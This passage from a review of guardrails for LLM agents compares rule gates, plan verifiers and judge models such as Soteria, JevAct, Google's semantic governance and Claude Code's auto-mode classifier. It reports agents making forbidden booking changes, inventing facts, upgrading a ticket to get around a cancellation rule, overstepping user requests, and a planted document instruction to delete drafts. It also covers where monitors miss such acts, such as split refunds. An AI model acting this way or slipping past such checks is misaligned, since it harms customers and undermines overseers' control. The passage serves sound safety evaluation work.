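A gate that never fires cannot change a job's outcome, so about 10 points is a fairer estimate of the gates' effect. Part of that effect may come from the rejection messages, which identify the rule the model broke. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

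When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model though no longer a current one, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This evidence is weaker because they did not replicate the result and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. All of the net gain came from the 18 jobs in which a gate fired, where success doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%. In three jobs, the gates fired and the agent did worse. Gates fired in 43 of 250 runs, compared with 83 for gpt-4o-mini, so the stronger model still attempted forbidden changes, but fewer of them. An even stronger model would presumably trigger the gates less often.

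Two negative controls, tests in which the gates should not help, support this account. On eight of the shop jobs, where the tools enforce their own rules, successes fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37 with the gates. Most of the loss came from a bug that made a gate block corrected attempts the tool would have accepted. The other control used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether models make correct tool calls, with a gate that checked calls against the declared tools. The gate never fired in 200 test cases, and the success rate barely changed (52.5% without it, 51.0% with it). The models' errors in that test were mainly wrong sequences of calls and mistakes about the state of the system, which such a check cannot detect.

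The size of the benefit depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks chosen because they often led to forbidden changes, the same gates raised success by 30 points. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second suitable benchmark and found none. The closest, a simulated workplace called WorkBench, has permissive tools, but its tasks rarely lead agents to break rules, and only one of the five gates tested on it ever fired.

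### Which gates were right

Reddy and colleagues also checked individual blocks, counting a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution omitted the blocked change and as false if it included the change. They added a fifth gate, on basic economy tickets, which they had left out of the main test. They also removed each of the five gates in turn and measured how the success rate changed.

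| Gate | Blocks | Correct | False | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rule | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy rule | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

Across all five gates, about one block in five was false. The cancellation gate made half of all the blocks, and none of them were false. Of the baggage gate's 42 blocks, 40 were false, although its rule looks just as suitable for code. The policy sets the number of free bags for each combination of three membership levels and three cabins, and charges $50 for each extra bag. A deterministic gate with a faulty rule repeats its mistake every time the same situation comes up.

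Removing any gate except the cancellation gate raised the success rate. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement. This is plausible given how often that gate fired and how accurate it was, but the removal figures are weak support for it. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only 2 points, while the main set of gates had raised it by 12.4. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, even though all nine of its blocks were correct. Four points is ten of the 250 runs, more than the number of blocks that gate made in the whole audit. Much of the variation in the removal figures is probably noise, so the precision figures are a better guide to the quality of each gate.

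### How much of this is hallucination?

Most of the errors these gates stopped were policy violations. The agent usually had the policy in its instructions and could look up the booking, but made a forbidden change anyway. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a gate can stop a forbidden action, but much weaker evidence that it can stop an action based on an invented fact.

The gate closest to a hallucination check requires the agent to read a record before changing it, because an agent that changes a booking it has never looked at may be guessing. The audit counted 70 of this gate's 90 blocks as correct, but it did not measure grounding. It counted a block as false if the blocked change matched the reference solution. Some of the 20 changes that matched may have been lucky guesses, which would count as hallucinated under a definition based on support. Others may have rested on what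 the customer had said, and blocking those would have been a mistake.

The gate also checks only that the agent has read a record. An agent can read a booking and then ignore or misremember what it contained. It can also read the wrong record, as agents did in the retail test where two customers shared a name and postcode, and the gate will then let it change that record. Success rose when the researchers removed this gate. The results are too noisy to prove that the gate did harm, but they give no sign that it helped.

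Job 48 is the experiment's closest case to a hallucinated premise. The customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With gates, gpt-4o-mini and a larger model, gpt-4.1, handled this job correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while versions without gates managed at most 1 in 16. The agent did not invent the false time, but the gate would have blocked the same call if it had, because the gate compares the booking's creation time with the clock. A more forceful prompt would probably not have helped, because the agent's error was about the booking, not the rule. This is only one job in fifty, but the mechanism is clear enough that the result should carry over to other facts in a trustworthy record.

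### Writing the rules or compiling them from policy

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, and the baggage gate shows how that can go wrong. Several groups now use a language model to turn a written policy into rules before the agent starts work. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model produced 16 rules from the airline policy in one call. The rules gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 test cases that the researchers had worked out by hand.

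*NOMOS* (2026) also compiles written policies into gates, but it counts violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. If it used the compiled rules to count violations, breaches of any rule the compiler had left out would go uncounted. The hand-written rules needed correction too, and the researchers added two of the shop rules after an audit.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, an older reasoning model, write AGENTSPEC rules from descriptions of the risks and some examples. The rules stopped 87% of risky code in new cases. Some were too narrow. A rule against deleting important configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against harmful pouring that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

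Some requirements don't fit a fixed rule at the tool call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers only the part of the benchmark's policies that a tool can enforce, using rules that a model drafts and people correct. *PolicyGuard* (2026) splits the airline policy into single requirements and sorts them by what a check would need. The $50 charge for an extra bag needs only the call's arguments. The number of free bags also needs a lookup of the customer's membership level and cabin. Two other requirements depend on the dialogue: the agent must get an explicit "yes" before any change, and it must not add bags that the customer did not request. The rule about unrequested bags directly bans one kind of invented user wish, so checking it takes something that can interpret the chat, such as a judge model.

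Policies can also be ambiguous. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but lets any customer pay for a better cabin. It doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flights. Cao found 15 gaps of this sort in the airline policy and two in the shop's. A later version of the benchmark allowed upgrading and then changing flights in one job and forbade it in another, without changing the policy text. Anyone who writes a gate for this policy has to choose an interpretation, which the gate will then enforce as if it were part of the policy. To forbid the combination, the gate would also have to check more than one call, because the upgrade and the flight change may each be allowed when it is requested.

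### Learning rules from failures

An agent's own mistakes can also be used to build a gate. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) start from a chess competition in which illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. They had the same model write a function called is_legal_action, which takes the board and a proposed move and returns true or false. Whenever the code proved wrong in the game, the model received the error and revised the function. If the finished check rejects a move during play, the model gets a warning and tries again.

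Learning took about 15 rounds on average, but 64 for chess. In separate test runs, the code reached 100% legal moves in all 145 games. Results were slightly worse in actual play, where some illegal moves still occurred in 7 of the 16 one-player games the researchers examined. The highest rate was 3.4% of moves, in the fifteen puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order.

Removing illegal moves helped a good deal in games the model had been losing because of them. Across 16 two-player games, the model with the check won 64.8% of its matches against the same model without it. But the check doesn't prevent bad strategy, because a chess move that gives away the queen is still legal. In the fifteen puzzle, the share of legal moves rose from 85% to 97%, while the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.11 to 0.16. In a gambling game where almost every move was already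 legal, the reward fell from 0.40 to 0.21, though with 20 matches per game that may be chance.

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model less freedom. The model chooses from six types of rule, such as "do A once before B" or "do not repeat an action that changed nothing", and fills in the details. Fixed software turns the result into a gate and tests it on logged runs. The software keeps the gate only if it would have blocked something in at least 30% of the failed runs and would rarely have blocked useful actions. This check is important because a model that sees only failed runs can propose a gate that blocks too much. In a simulated web shop, such a gate would have wrongly blocked actions in 61.4% of the successful runs.

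The method also allowed a comparison between a gate and a written instruction. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, some tasks end in failure if the agent turns to the object under test before turning to the thermometer. The agent broke the target rule in 70% of runs without a gate, 70% with the rule in its prompt, and none with the rule as a gate. In the web shop, the rate was 40% without the rule, 39% with the prompt and 1% with the gate. Average scores out of 100 rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in the web shop. This is the best evidence here that enforcing a rule can work where stating it does not, although it comes from simple simulations. The percentages cover only the rules under test, and the method produced usable rules for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 types of task.

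In the same study, AGENTSPEC with model-written rules did worse than no gate. It completed 34% of simulated household tasks, compared with 80% for a basic agent, and none of the web shop tasks. Zhao and colleagues were testing a rival system in their own set-up, so this may not show AGENTSPEC at its best. Still, the result suggests that developers should test model-written rules on successful runs before installing them.

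Lou et al. and the MetaAct team could learn rules because their simulations show when an action or task has failed. A game rejects an illegal move, and a failed science task ends with a low score. A permissive booking system, however, accepts a forbidden cancellation and reports success, so an airline would need another way to find wrongly cancelled bookings before it could learn rules from them.

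## Can a whole plan be checked before its first step?

A sequence of calls can break a rule even when each call passes on its own. Suppose the shop limits unapproved refunds to $200 each and adds a daily limit of $500 per customer. The agent pays one customer $150 four times in one day. A gate that checks each call separately would allow all four payments because each is under $200, but they total $600. A gate that also tracked the day's total would block the fourth payment, but the customer would already have $450. If the payments were really one $600 refund split to avoid a manager's approval, most of it would have been paid before the block.

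*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from the simulated airline jobs. A customer asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to cancel two bookings. The agent upgraded one of them to business class and then cancelled it. The airline lets customers upgrade and cancel business class tickets. *SOTERIA* counts the combination as a way around the cancellation rule, but the benchmark gave the run full marks.

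### Rules about the order of calls

One remedy is for the gate to keep a record of earlier calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a language for writing rules about sequences. A Before rule can require that the agent identify the customer before it opens an order, and that the order belong to that customer. An After rule can require an agent that opens a file to close it later, and a Seq rule requires that two calls both happen, in a given order.

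Agent-C keeps a record of every call, its arguments and its result. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the model has to generate a different call.

On an earlier version of the same customer service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks without Agent-C, and in every task with it. The share of tasks it completed within the policy rose only slightly, from 76.5% to 80.5% for retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% for airline. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the checks increased the average task time by 44%. The policy results measure whether the agent broke the policy, not whether it hallucinated.

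The solver checks only whether the run can still end without breaking a rule, so it detects some faults late. An agent that has opened a file could always close it later, so the After rule blocks nothing while the run continues. If the agent stops without closing the file, Agent-C can only mark the run as having ended in error. The first three $150 refunds would pass for the same reason. To stop the first one, a gate would need advance information about the others.

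### Proving a plan before it runs

Most agents choose each tool call after seeing the result of the last, so there is no whole plan to check. Some systems make the model write one first. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for safety-critical control systems, has the model produce a complete plan before any tool runs, and users can approve, edit or reject individual steps. If the plan is in a formal language, software can check it as well.

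The method comes from program verification. Each tool has a contract made up of a precondition P, which must be true before the call, and a postcondition Q, which will be true afterwards. The verifier goes through the plan in order and keeps a list of established facts, K. At each step it has to prove that K implies P. If it succeeds, it adds Q to K and moves on.

Take the customer with the broken kettle. The shop gives refunds only after the item has come back, but the model assumes that the kettle is already in the warehouse and writes this plan:

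| Step | Call | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o = get_order(7315) | None | The order exists |
| 2 | confirm_owner(o, customer) | The order exists | The customer owns the order |
| 3 | initiate_refund(o, o.total) | The customer owns the order, the item is back, and the amount is at most the order total | The refund is paid |
| 4 | send_email("Your refund has gone through") | The refund is paid | The customer has the news |

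Suppose that steps 1 and 2 end the run if the order is missing or belongs to someone else. Step 1 needs nothing, and step 2 needs only what step 1 establishes. At step 3 the verifier has to prove:

exists(o) ∧ owned(o) ⇒ owned(o) ∧ returned(o) ∧ o.total ≤ o.total

The solver looks for a situation in which the left side is true and the right side is false. It finds one immediately: an order that exists and belongs to the customer but has not been returned. The verifier rejects the plan before any call runs. Step 4 would have passed, since step 3's postcondition satisfies step 4's precondition.

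The model cannot repair the plan by writing that the kettle is back, because only a tool's postcondition can add that fact to the list. It has to insert a call such as check_return(o) and pay only if the result is yes. The same method would catch the four small refunds if the refund tool's contract included the daily limit. The verifier would add up the amounts and reject the plan before the first payment.

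However, the proof does not depend on the number 7315, so if the customer has two orders and the model picked the wrong one, the corrected plan still passes.

### Soteria

He and colleagues built a full system called Soteria on this method. A language model drafts the tool contracts and sequence rules from the written policy, and people then check them clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 sequence rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon, a set of long tasks. The researchers used only the Toolathlon tasks that involve files, documents and the command line.

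For each request, the model writes a plan that works like a flowchart. Each box makes at most one call, and earlier results decide which arrow to follow. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the sequence rules. In one example, a plan looks up a booking, works out its age and cancels it if it is less than 24 hours old. Dafny rejects the plan because no step checks whether the customer has already flown part of the booking. The model gets the failed rule as feedback and can retry up to eight times.

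For common procedures such as cancellation, the researchers verified sub-plans in advance, which the model can use like tools. With these sub-plans, 65 of 68 airline plans by GPT-5.4-mini passed within the budget, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

If no version of the plan passes, Soteria proceeds with the best partly verified one. The model that carries out the plan receives the remaining steps as a list but can choose other calls. A runtime monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the contracts and rules before it runs. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can check the plan for another route. A stricter mode runs only fully verified plans and allows only the calls in them.

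A few of the rules target invented facts. One requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the booking. The verifier tracks which tool results contributed to each value, so a plan with a made-up figure fails. The rule checks only that the amount depends on the lookup, so a plan that took the booking's price and doubled it for the refund would pass.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and counted no violations at all, while none of the four alternatives kept to the rules in more than 93% of tasks on any benchmark. They also added the parts of the system one at a time on the 50 airline jobs:

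| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With runtime monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan removed three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, so most of the violations it still had after verification probably occurred when it departed from the plan. The monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the final count of zero is less impressive than it looks. Some of the other systems' violations may have been harmless. For example, an agent that cancelled a trip without calling the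 tool that checks for flown segments broke a rule even if the whole trip was still in the future.

Soteria greatly increased task completion for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of shop tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% under the best alternative. In the shop, much of the gain came from guiding the model rather than blocking its actions. Without guardrails, the model gathered everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human in 23 tasks. The plan specified which change to make. The advantage is uncertain for GPT-5.4-mini. In five repeat runs of the airline tasks with only three retries, it averaged 50.8% success with Soteria and 48.0% with AGENTSPEC's single-call rules, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

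Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer sends a message, which raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. Planning one message at a time also limits how many future steps the verifier can check. If a customer asked for the four $150 refunds in four separate messages, Soteria would write four short plans, each acceptable on its own, and the monitor would have to stop them.

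A verifier also finds only the sequences someone has thought to forbid. Soteria's cancellation rule accepts a booking if an earlier lookup showed business class. As written, the rule would apparently allow the upgrade trick if the agent looked up the booking again after upgrading and made the flown-segment check.

### Models propose, verifiers test

Soteria's division of labour matches the one Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans reliably, but are good at suggesting candidates. A model should therefore propose a plan, and external verifiers should test it and return any errors they find until a plan passes. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that the verifiers guarantee that an accepted plan is correct, while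 the chance of finding a correct plan depends on the model.

The evidence for the pessimistic half was strong at the time. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could run without errors and reach the goal. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 block-stacking problems, but none when the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading ones. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planner, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were recalling plans rather than working them out. In a graph-colouring test, self-checking made GPT-4's results worse because it failed to recognise correct answers and went on to settle on wrong ones.

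The claim about planning no longer holds for newer models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional planners, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Disguising the names in the tasks still lowered the models' scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed competitive with the best planners.

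This weakens the case for external verifiers less than one might expect. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks, and a separate validation tool decided which plans were correct. The comparison measured how well models write plans and did not test whether they have become better at checking their own. The tasks also came with a complete formal description of what every action needs and does, which a shop would have to write for itself.

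### Guardrails that read the plan

When nobody has written contracts, a trained model can check the plan instead. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, trained a small model called Safiron to do this. They had language models write harmless plans and then insert risks into them, for example by changing one step or by diverting the plan to a different goal. Safiron labels a plan harmless or risky, names the type of risk and gives a reason.

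Their test set, Pre-Exec Bench, contains 1,001 harmless plans and 671 with inserted risks. Human reviewers had approved all of the plans for inclusion. Safiron caught 97.3% of the risky plans and classified 94.9% of all plans correctly. GPT-5, without special training, caught 99.0% of the risky plans but classified only 42.5% of all plans correctly, less than the 60% it would have scored by calling every plan harmless. These figures imply that GPT-5 flagged about 95% of the harmless plans, compared with about 7% for Safiron.

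Safiron is usable where GPT-5 was not, but the test favours it because models inserted the risks in the same four ways as in its training data. The results may therefore not carry over to mistakes that agents make unprompted. Huang and colleagues list hallucination among the causes of risky plans but don't measure how many hallucinated plans Safiron catches. Safiron also named the right type of risk for only 65% of the risky plans it caught, so its explanation would often mislead an agent trying to repair the plan.

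A model that checks a plan before it runs also has to work without the tools' results. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guardrail to judge one step at a time, notes that Safiron's training data does not include what the agent observes after each action. For example, a plan to refund order 7315 may look fine until the lookup returns a different customer's name.

### When the contracts are wrong

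A formal proof also depends on how accurately the contracts describe the world. Suppose check_return has the postcondition "the item is back", but the shop's software sets that field when the courier scans the label at the customer's door. The corrected refund plan passes every check, and the shop refunds the customer while the kettle is still in the courier's van. The false statement comes from the contract, not the model, and the verifier will accept every plan that relies on it.

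A correct description can also go out of date. If a colleague refunds the same order by hand between the agent's lookup and its payment, the customer gets the money twice. Kamath et al. assume that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent works. He et al. assume that the contracts describe the tools accurately, although Soteria compares each result with the postcondition and aborts the run if they conflict. This check would catch a cancellation tool that returned an active booking, but not the courier's scan, because in that case the tool returns exactly what the contract specifies.

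Observing the page more often narrows the gap. Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026), in *Agents on a LEASH*, borrow a routine from robotics for agents that use web browsers. People break the task into very small steps, and the agent checks the page before and after each one. To log in, it first confirms that the page has a username box, then types the name, then reads the box to see whether the name is there. If it typed the name into the password box by mistake, the second check finds the username box still empty. The agent stops if either check fails.

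Michelson and colleagues used this method to screen papers submitted to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Reviewers agreed with 82 of the agent's first 91 decisions, or 90%. That figure measures how well the agent judged the papers, not how many wrong actions the extra looks prevented. The agent's most common error was failing to find a button or box, and in those cases it noticed and stopped.

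The researchers compared the LEASH agent with Comet, a commercial browser agent from Perplexity, on a copy of the journal's site with five test papers. In one of three runs, Comet made up web addresses six times and tried to call a programming interface it had no reason to use. The LEASH agent got every paper right in all three runs. The comparison is tiny, and it can't separate the effect of looking from the effect of having people write the steps.

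In the refund example, the agent would read the return record and the payment history immediately before paying, then read the payment history again before emailing the customer. The first check would probably catch the colleague's refund, but it could miss a payment made between that check and the agent's own payment. The second check could stop a false email but could not undo a wrong payment. Neither would help with the kettle in the van, since both rely on the shop's records. In LEASH, a language model also does the checking, and Michelson and colleagues acknowledge that it can be mistaken.

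## Can a second model judge what rules cannot decide?

Some questions have no answer in any database field. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent, "What would I get back if I cancelled?", and the agent proposes cancel_reservation. The booking may qualify for cancellation, but its record doesn't show whether the customer wants to cancel. Database records also don't show whether a support agent really tried the remedies it should try before giving up. Any answers would be in the conversation, which a judge model can interpret but a fixed rule cannot.

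### What the judge sees and what it returns

Software outside the agent intercepts the call, as it does for a fixed rule, and assembles a text for the judge. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, which documents a commercial gate of this kind, lists the inputs as the user's current request, the organisation's rules, the list of tools, the conversation so far and the proposed calls. Other designers deliberately leave out some of these inputs.

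Most judges are ordinary language models that write out a verdict, often with a reason. Decision models, a newer kind, instead take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two decision models with three ordinary judges at grading finished texts. The ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, and each decision model was significantly less accurate than an ordinary judge in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

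A threshold turns a probability into a decision. Suppose the gate blocks a cancellation if the judge estimates a probability of 5% or less that the user requested it. For the customer who only asked about a refund, an estimate of 3% would block the call, but an estimate of 20% would let it through, even though it means the customer probably never asked to cancel. A higher threshold would block that call too, along with some from customers who did ask to cancel but worded it vaguely.

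Judges are slower than fixed rules. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested one such gate, in which a decision model with 27 billion parameters took 2.7 seconds per request on a data-centre GPU handling four requests at once. The AGENTSPEC rules took one to three milliseconds. The estimated cost per customer service task is small, at $0.0015 to $0.0017 for the decision model and about $0.02 with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

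A gate can also pass the judge's objections back to the agent. *ToolSafe* (2026) trained a model to judge each tool call and compared two ways of using its verdicts. Ending the run at the first bad verdict made agents safer but reduced the number of tasks they completed, while returning the objections as feedback improved both safety and task completion. The tests mainly covered attacks on agents, so they don't show how well the judge detects invented facts.

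### Fixed questions about a conversation

JevAct, the gate in *Think Before You Act*, combines fixed rules with a judge. Before the agent starts work, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the written policy into code and yes/no questions. The code handles whatever the tool records can establish, such as the hours since a booking, and the questions cover what requires reading the conversation.

For the simulated airline jobs, the model wrote 86 questions about six tools that change data. Its instructions were to cover where each argument came from, whether the user chose it or only agreed after the agent suggested it, and whether the user wanted the action at all. These questions target invented facts and wishes much more directly than the airline rules that Reddy and colleagues wrote by hand. A logical rule then combines the answers. For a cancellation, the rule requires, among other things, that the reservation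 number match one in the tool results, that the agent has obtained a reason, and that the user has explicitly confirmed.

When the agent proposes a change, the code runs first, and then Kev-27B, an open decision model, answers the questions. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less; otherwise it counts as "yes". JevAct therefore lets the agent go ahead when the answer is unknown, whereas the Instruction Completion Protocol stops it. This keeps false blocks rare, but it also lets changes through when "yes" is unlikely but still above 5%.

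The researchers also dropped 17 of the airline questions because each had led to confident objections to more than 10% of the logged calls to its tool. They assumed that real violations are rare, so a question that led to so many objections must be bad. But if an agent makes the same mistake often enough, this filter would remove the question that catches it.

In the telecom jobs, where agents mostly fail by giving up too early, a second check runs before the agent hands the customer to a human. The judge goes through a checklist of remedies and marks each as settled or open. One remedy is to turn on roaming, which matters only if the customer is travelling. The instructions for writing the checklist specify that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out, so an agent that assumed the customer was at home would have to ask.

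When JevAct rejects a proposal, it discards it and gives the agent the objections so that the agent can try again. It allows two such revisions for a change to the data and one for a hand-off. The next proposal then runs unchecked, even if it repeats a call that the code has already shown to break the policy. The second rejection includes an instruction to reply to the user instead of calling the tool, but nothing enforces it. JevAct is therefore mainly advisory, and not a structural brake in the strict sense.

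### What JevAct improved

The researchers ran eleven models as agents, with and without JevAct, though not every model on every benchmark. Besides the airline and telecom jobs, they used the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). For seven of the agents, the table gives the percentage of tasks each solved in all three runs, first without JevAct and then with it.

| Agent | Telecom (114 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | BFCL (800 tasks) |
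|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4 → 17.5 | 36.0 → 46.0 | 38.2 → 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5 → 80.7 | 72.0 → 76.0 | 55.9 → 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6 → 82.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.1 → 34.2 | 48.0 → 44.0 | 33.6 → 33.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.9 → 51.8 | 42.0 → 50.0 | 39.9 → 47.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.9 → 81.6 | 74.0 → 76.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.5 → 68.4 | 68.0 → 66.0 | 41.4 → 45.1 |

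All eight agents in the telecom test improved, by an average of 16.9 points. Even the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, gained eight points. But much of this gain probably came from making agents continue when they would have given up, which is useful but different from stopping a bad action. The judge was also poor at distinguishing necessary remedies from unnecessary ones. In a replay of 609 hand-offs, it pointed out 319 of 533 remedies that the task required, but also 193 of 245 that it did not. An unnecessary remedy on a phone does little harm, so the agents could still benefit. When the researchers used a different model to play the customer, the gain disappeared, with a change of −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

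The airline jobs are a better test of a gate because the danger there is a wrong change to a booking. Four of six agents improved and two got worse. Each task is worth two points, so most of these changes amount to one or two tasks.

BFCL has no written policy, so JevAct used two generic checks, one of which is whether the user requested the change or a tool error requires it. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all nine agents, by 0.1 to 9.6 points, but the share solved at least once fell for five of them. The gate seems to have made those five agents more consistent without enabling them to solve more tasks.

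### How much of the gain came from the judge?

In a single run of the airline jobs, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50.0% of tasks without the gate and 72.0% with it. The code checks alone reached 68.0% and the judge's questions alone 57.1%, so adding the judge to the code checks gained four points, or two tasks. Returning every change once for reconsideration, right or wrong, left the score at 50.0%, so the content of the objections mattered for GPT-4.1. It apparently didn't matter for gpt-oss-120b, which in another test gained as much from random rejections as from the full gate.

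The researchers also ran the judge alone on 260 labelled airline calls, 101 of them wrong. Kev-27B caught 32 of the wrong calls and objected to 2 of the 159 good ones. Its precision was 94%, but it missed about two-thirds of the wrong calls. Some of the misses were due to the compiled questions rather than the judge, since 42 of the 101 wrong calls failed none of them. The questions encode the airline's policy, and many of those 42 calls complied with the policy but were not what the customer wanted.

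The smallest version, Kev-0.8B, flagged none of the 260 calls. With it as the judge, the full gate still raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 52.7% to 66.0%, so most of that gain probably came from the code. In a separate set of runs with GPT-4.1, the success rate was 65.3% with the 27-billion-parameter judge and 58.0% with the smallest, so the judge may still contribute something. These measurements cover wrong calls of every kind and don't isolate those that rest on an invented fact.

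### Google's policy engine

Companies already sell judges of this kind. *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released its Semantic governance policies as a preview on 20 November 2026. The design comes from academic work by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. A company writes its rules in plain English, and a language model compares each proposed call with those rules and with what the user asked for. If the call fails either test, the engine replaces it with a denial message before the agent's software receives it, which blocks the call more firmly than JevAct does.

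*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The only rule forbids sending unpublished quarterly results to anyone outside the company. The system allows an email to the company's controller but blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts, and the system blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. Code could check the addresses, but it could not easily determine whether an email contains unpublished results or whether the user wanted the drafts deleted.

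Google's judge has access only to the text it receives. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec advises customers to include any fact that a policy depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, in the agent's instructions. The judge can detect that an order number does not appear in the conversation, but it cannot look the number up in an order database. A sample log in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows the judge approving a refund because the user requested one and the order number met a length rule. An invented number of the right length would pass both checks.

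The same engineer warns that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them, and recommends a trial period in which the engine logs verdicts without blocking anything. Google's documentation gives no miss or false-block rates. Faisal reports that Google plans to test the feature on AgentDojo, but that benchmark measures resistance to attacks rather than detection of hallucinated plans.

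### The classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives rates for a judge that decides whether Claude Code may act without asking the user. Fixed rules first allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files and editing files within the project. A model then judges the rest in two stages, starting with a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. In the second stage, it reasons at length about the actions the filter flagged.

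| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure because those 52 actions came from real sessions where the agent overstepped without an attacker. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user had said to clean up a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

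The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot sway the judge toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may carry an attacker's instructions. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the judge's input therefore doesn't show whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against attacks. The judge can still block the call because the user never named the job, but it would then do so even if the agent had carefully looked the name up.

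In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the judge stopped 89% of them. The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects, but ordinary users are not very careful either, since they approve 97% of the requests they get.

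An outside test produced much worse figures. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, reports that the researchers wrote 128 requests for jobs such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, varying how specific and how risky each request was. Over 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of the bad ones and blocked 19.8% of the good ones. Part of the reason is that the fixed rules let 93 actions through without sending them to the judge. Among the other 160, the judge still missed 70.3% of the bad ones. Another model supplied the labels, with some human checking, and Anthropic has since strengthened the judge. Even so, the gap between 17% and 70% shows how much a miss rate depends on which cases are tested.

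### Does the judge share the agent's mistakes?

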